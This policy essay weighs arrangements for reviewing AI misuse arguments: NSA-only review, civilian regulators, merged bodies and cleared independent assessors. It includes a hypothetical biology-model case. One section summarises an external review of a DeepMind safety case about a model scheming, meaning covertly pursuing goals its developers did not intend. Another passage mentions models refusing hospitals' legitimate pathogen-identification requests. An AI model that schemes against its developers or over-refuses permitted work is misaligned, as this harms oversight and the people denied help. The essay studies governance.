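The NSA can benefit from a weakness as long as other people don't know about it. If the agency sees each finding first, it may spend a week checking whether publication would be dangerous, or a year using the weakness to read foreign messages. Outsiders couldn't tell which it was doing, because nothing would be published in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that the NSA put protection first this time. On 2 December, earlier than the companies had expected, it advised everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It disclosed the hazard but withheld the mathematical details. The NRC could have taken a similar approach to the spill at Erwin. The warning also caused financial losses, as Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. But one public warning can't show whether the agency is keeping other weaknesses secret.

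The pause may also have greatly reduced American companies' lead. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on cryptography during that time, the pause used up about two thirds of the American lead in this field. The estimate is rough, and the lead in cryptography may differ from the general lead in AI. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

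Stopping the research could also weaken the review of misuse risk. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. If the pause covers those tests, the companies will have to argue that a new model is safe to release without knowing how good it is at breaking codes. If the pause covers only the search for new attacks, the tests can continue, but the two are hard to separate because the most convincing way to test whether a model can find a new attack is to have it search for one.

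A clearance requirement would affect foreigners most. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and one source told Reuters that some cryptographers might be forbidden to read their own work after it was classified. This goes further than the nuclear rules on restricted information, which mainly limit who may read about a plant's defences. The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Its attempt to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s eventually failed.

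The companies are the only outsiders who know enough to dispute the findings with the NSA, but they have reasons not to push too hard, because they sell to the government and one of them has already had its best models suspended within 90 minutes. An independent cryptographer would be freer to object but hasn't seen the weaknesses.

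## Who should review AI misuse arguments

Only people who have seen the weak codes can judge whether the NSA was right to ask for a pause. Applied to every kind of misuse, this reasoning becomes the main case for letting a security agency review AI developers' arguments. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a misuse argument is sound depends on secret knowledge about threats.
2. Only security agencies have that knowledge.
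3. Whoever has the knowledge needed to judge a misuse argument should decide whether it is good enough.
4. Security agencies should therefore decide.

### How much depends on secrets

Although most claims in a misuse argument don't depend on threat intelligence, the estimated number of attackers does, and raising it from five to ten a year reversed the decision in the earlier hypothetical calculation.

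The same calculation suggests that a reviewer may need very little of the secret information. The protected model raised each attacker's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, and the limit was 0.02 extra successful attacks a year, so the model passes with six attackers (0.018) and fails with seven (0.021). The reviewer only needs to know whether there are more than six attackers, not the agency's estimate or the intelligence reports. If better AI safeguards cut the added chance to 0.03 points, the model would pass with up to 66 attackers, and the reviewer might hardly need to ask the agency about the number.

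An agency could reasonably worry that even yes-or-no answers would reveal the estimate. Ten of them can identify a single number between 1 and 1,024, so somebody who kept asking about slightly different limits could work it out. Some intelligence, such as a report that a terrorist group has recruited a microbiologist, also can't be expressed as a number. Somebody with a clearance has to read it and consider which claims it affects.

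### Who has the secrets

The second premise is true of nuclear weapon design, most of which is classified in the United States, but it is much weaker for chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with the Commerce Department's testing centre. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

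A supporter of NSA review could answer that civilians can test only for dangers they know about. For example, an intelligence service might learn that a group is interested in an obscure compound, which a public benchmark may not include. But the service could add its own secret questions without running the rest of the test.

Governments can also share secret knowledge with other bodies. The NRC, a civilian regulator, has staff with security clearances who use intelligence to set the design basis threat. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for RAND (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), suggests sharing intelligence with AI developers and giving them more access to the government's programmes for vetting staff. Each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely, so sharing works better with a few reviewers than with hundreds.

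Expertise is harder to move than documents. If the NSA is the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the best models, that is a good practical reason to use it now, but the shortage elsewhere is partly the result of the government's own choices. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Trump administration has cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA is one of the three agencies jointly responsible for setting up the classified tests.

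### Who should set the limit

The third premise conflates measuring a risk with deciding whether to accept it. Governments usually separate the two. For example, intelligence analysts estimate how an enemy would respond to an air strike, and elected leaders decide whether to order one.

The best reply is that a minister who relies on a two-page summary may misunderstand it or take too long, which is a real problem in an emergency. To deal with emergencies, a security agency could have the power to stop a release for a few days without having the final decision on every model, much as the TSA can issue an order at once and then face a review within 90 days.

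Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to letting national security set the limit on acceptable risk at all. They argue that AI developers and safety organisations have used a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk, especially in military systems. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who became a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought similar to the everyday risks people accept. He also thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with measuring the risk.

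Suppose a model would add 0.03 successful attacks a year, above the limit of 0.02. An official worried about China might approve it anyway because a rival Chinese model was due next month. If the limit was secret, no outsider would know that the official had relaxed it. Even people who want to slow AI down reason partly in this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that limits on the pace of AI must be balanced against building the technology safely within democracies.

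The American record doesn't fully support the objection. The NSA has reportedly held back several models and asked companies to pause their cryptography research, both stricter measures than the developers wanted. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about the military's use of AI, and they blame developers more than security agencies. Their argument may apply best to a government that is strict about what the public can use but lenient about what its own forces can. A legislature could guard against that double standard by setting the limit, or at least the method for choosing it, before anyone reviews a model.

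So the security agency has a good claim to be heard, but not to decide everything. A reviewer should not approve a model without hearing from the agency on how many attackers there are, which governments might steal the model, and nuclear weapons.

### What outsiders found in a DeepMind safety case

Reviewers can find a lot using only public information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause such harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

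Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They worked mostly from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind.

The reviewers disputed the premise about stealth by citing two real accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. The Knight Capital example is weaker because its loss fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is a loss of $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike crash meets that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain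 alone.

The reviewers had to invent that bar because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, DeepMind said that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society does, the developer has to state what its argument covers. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

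A misuse argument could have all of these faults, and people can notice them without a security clearance. But the review is limited as evidence. DeepMind's case was about scheming, so the reviewers didn't have to judge how many people want a biological weapon. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had written it as research.

Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing safety cases where possible. When a developer has to withhold some evidence, they want it to disclose that the evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers.

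### A security agency alone

The American review of models' cyber abilities is close to this arrangement. The NSA Director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the classified threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The agency may soon have more models to review, since its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

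A single agency can act quickly, and few people have to see the secrets. For nuclear weapons this may be the best arrangement.

The drawback of review by the agency is that nobody else knows enough to correct it. Similarly, Japan's nuclear regulator kept the American briefings to itself before Fukushima, and hardly anybody outside it could ask why. The agency might also want to exploit a weakness it learns about, as the NSA does with weaknesses in codes.

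### A civilian body that consults security experts

A civilian reviewer can employ biologists, cover many kinds of misuse and publish most of its work. It can also hear from people whom AI safeguards obstruct. Britain's AI Security Institute works somewhat like this, though it can't stop a model's release.

The laptop ban shows the danger of relying on consultation, because Europe's aviation safety agency could assess only the fire risk. A civilian AI reviewer would be in the same position if an intelligence service gave it only a reassuring paragraph, and might not realise how much the service had left out.

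It could also lack power or staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI blueprint under which the Commerce Department's centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline, so developers would benefit from slow evaluations.

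The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in July by one Republican and one Democrat, has a stronger sanction. It would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. But the bill has drawn criticism for how little it provides for the office that would implement it, as the title of *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* suggests.

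*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine high-risk fields, estimates that such a public body might need hundreds of staff in the United States or the EU. Only a small share of them would be needed to read the arguments. The DeepMind review took about four months of one person's time. If five developers each submitted an argument every two months, there would be 30 a year, and reviewing each one once would take 120 months of work, or about ten full-time reviewers. Six people working full-time could finish a review in roughly three weeks, within the 30 days that the American scheme allows. Most of the other staff would run the tests, which the DeepMind reviewers didn't do.

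### One merged body

A misuse argument combines its claims in a single calculation, so reviewing it requires knowing both how long a filter will withstand attack and how long attackers will keep trying. A merged safety and security regulator can have experts on each question work together. It can also notice when a measure protects against misuse but causes an accident, or the reverse.

Safety and security reviewers still have to talk to each other. At Japan's merged nuclear regulator, a security warning took 120 days to reach the commissioners. An AI regulator's cleared analysts could similarly learn about a new group of attackers and not tell the colleagues who were approving a weaker filter. If the analysts did tell them and the two sides disagreed, the public might never learn about the disagreement.

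Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to make developers protect their models. The strictest would create an "AI Safety and Security Institute" within the Commerce Department that could send inspectors, try to break into companies' systems, and suspend operations. They rate this option highest for security and most capable of stopping foreign governments, but also most burdensome for companies. These ratings are judgements based on seven US regulatory schemes and interviews, not measurements. The institute would mainly check how well developers secure their systems, so it would need biologists and jailbreak testers before it could judge a full misuse argument.

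Amodei's proposals would also use the same tests for accident and misuse risks. In June he called for AI to be tested like cars, aircraft and drugs, with the government able to block or reverse a release (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he added that the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, and that the government could block training and internal use as well as releases (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

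The outline leaves open whether government agencies, third parties they license, or both would do the testing. But Amodei does want a defined process for blocking a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The sudden suspension of two Anthropic models in June may have influenced this condition, though a defined process would protect other developers too.

### Two bodies and an official who settles disputes

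For AI misuse, a safety body and a security body would each review the claims they understand and would have to assess how their decisions affected the other's work. Before demanding a stricter filter, for example, the security body would have to ask who needs the answers it would block. Hugging Face's security team needed such answers during a break-in, but commercial models refused its requests. A named official with a security clearance would settle disagreements between the two bodies.

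The Secretary of Transportation already has this role when the FAA and the TSA disagree about airworthiness. Nobody had that role in the dispute over the laser near El Paso, which ended with the FAA closing the airspace.

This arrangement keeps a second opinion, but the official may not be neutral. If an attack follows a decision to loosen a filter, newspapers will name the official who made it, but probably nobody will notice if a strict filter delays a vaccine by a month. So the official has a personal reason to side with the security body almost every time. Requiring the official to publish a reason for each ruling would help a little.

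The law would also have to specify what happens while the official decides. If the stricter view applies in the meantime, either body can block a model by starting a dispute. If the developer can go ahead, it has an incentive to prolong the dispute.

### Independent reviewers with clearances

In the fifth arrangement, people who work for neither the developer nor the deciding agency see the restricted evidence and give the government their assessment. The Catawba case is encouraging because the cleared lawyer and expert brought about extra precautions at the plant even though they lost.

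The Federation of American Scientists proposes a version of this for the NSA's review. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Under its plan, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, which outside organisations run for the government, include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

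This would be a real improvement, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The assessors would be independent of AI developers but much less independent of the agency they were checking. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. The government could reduce this problem by letting another department choose and pay the assessors, or by having them report to Congress as well.

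Other proposals rely on private reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for a market of private auditors, some of them non-profit, with deep and secure access to developers' non-public information. Such a market, it says, would keep companies from grading their own work without relying entirely on the government's expertise. A commentator in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Several competing firms might invent them faster than one agency.

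A developer may choose a friendly auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would have a separate body accredit and fund evaluators. Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body would test. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), most of the body's board would be independent. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the body's tests before developers could sell them in the United States.

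Amodei's outline would place evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun doing this. Such an evaluator could see whether a filter was on, but would learn nothing about a foreign government's plans unless an intelligence service shared them.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part in the most critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, and that supervised private auditors handle most of the rest. In the fields they studied, public bodies did more of the auditing when the information was sensitive, the risks to outsiders were large or uncertain, and checking a company's claims was expensive. The FAA, for instance, is heavily involved in designing aircraft audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio equipment, private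 auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only supervises the auditors.

One study proposes leaving security audits largely to the private market, because such audits are well established in other industries. That is probably right for checking passwords and access records. It is harder to accept for checking defenses against theft by a foreign intelligence service, because the auditor needs to know what that service can do. The study also describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure which division works best.

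### One argument, two routes

An invented example shows how a merged body and a pair of bodies would handle the same argument. A company wants to release a model that is good at biology. In a public summary, the company claims that the added risk stays below 0.02 successful attacks a year as long as no more than six people a year attempt one. It explains its reasoning there and identifies which evidence is restricted. A restricted annex contains the test questions, known jailbreaks and details of how the company protects the model weights. The company doesn't know how many attackers there are and never sees the government's estimate, which is five.

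| Claim | One merged body | Two bodies and a named official |
|---|---|---|
| No more than six people a year will attempt an attack | Its cleared analysts check the estimate | The security body answers yes or no |
| Without AI safeguards, the model cuts the work from 300 days to 100 | Its biologists repeat some of the trials | The safety body's biologists do the same |
| The AI safeguards add 100 days | Its jailbreak testers attack them | The safety body's testers attack them |
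| Nobody can steal the weights | Its security inspectors test the defences | The security body tests them |
| The company can repair a failure within a month | Its auditors run a drill | The safety body's auditors run a drill |
| The added risk is below the limit | Its head decides | The safety body decides, unless the security body objects |

The model is approved under both routes because five attackers would add 0.015 successful attacks a year. Outsiders can read the summary and comment on it. For instance, a biologist might point out that the company had tested its filter only with questions in English.

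The two bodies have more trouble with an employee who could secretly switch the filter off. The safety body may see this as an insider threat and therefore the security body's job, while the security body may see anything about filters as the safety body's job. The official has to assign it to one of them. The head of the merged body can simply send an inspector.

Three months later, hospitals complain that the model refuses to help identify pathogens in patients' samples. The company proposes a looser filter for all users. Testers find that with this filter, the AI safeguards would add only 70 days, so 8% of attackers would persist instead of 5%. If one in ten of those succeeds, as before, each attacker's added chance of success doubles to 0.6 percentage points. Five attackers would add 0.03 successful attacks a year, and the model would pass only if there were three or fewer attackers.

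The company has to report the change before making it. Ortega wants developers to write their argument as a "national security case" before release and to report anything that weakens it within 24 hours. That deadline suits an unexpected jailbreak, but it is too late for a change the company has planned. The American rule for nuclear plants works better for planned changes because it requires an assessment beforehand.

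In the merged regulator, the biologist who has heard from the hospitals and the analyst who knows the estimate can meet the same afternoon. They agree to loosen the filter only for hospital laboratories whose identity the company has verified. An inspector checks how easily someone could steal a laboratory's account, and the regulator approves the change within a week. The regulator publishes the new rule but doesn't disclose that its biologists had wanted a looser filter for everyone.

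With two bodies, the safety body supports the company's original proposal, and the security body objects that there are more than three attackers. The official reads both positions and chooses the same compromise two weeks later. The hospitals wait longer, but the official's published ruling describes the disagreement, so hospitals that still can't get answers know which decision to challenge.

The ruling may also reveal more than the security body wanted. A careful reader can infer that there were four, five or six attackers, because the first approval suggested no more than six and the objection suggests more than three. That range would help an attacker very little, but a change in the security body's answer would help more. If the security body had said "three or fewer" in May and "more than three" in June, a group that formed in between might guess that somebody had noticed it. The official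 could avoid this by publishing the ruling immediately and the security body's answer a year later.
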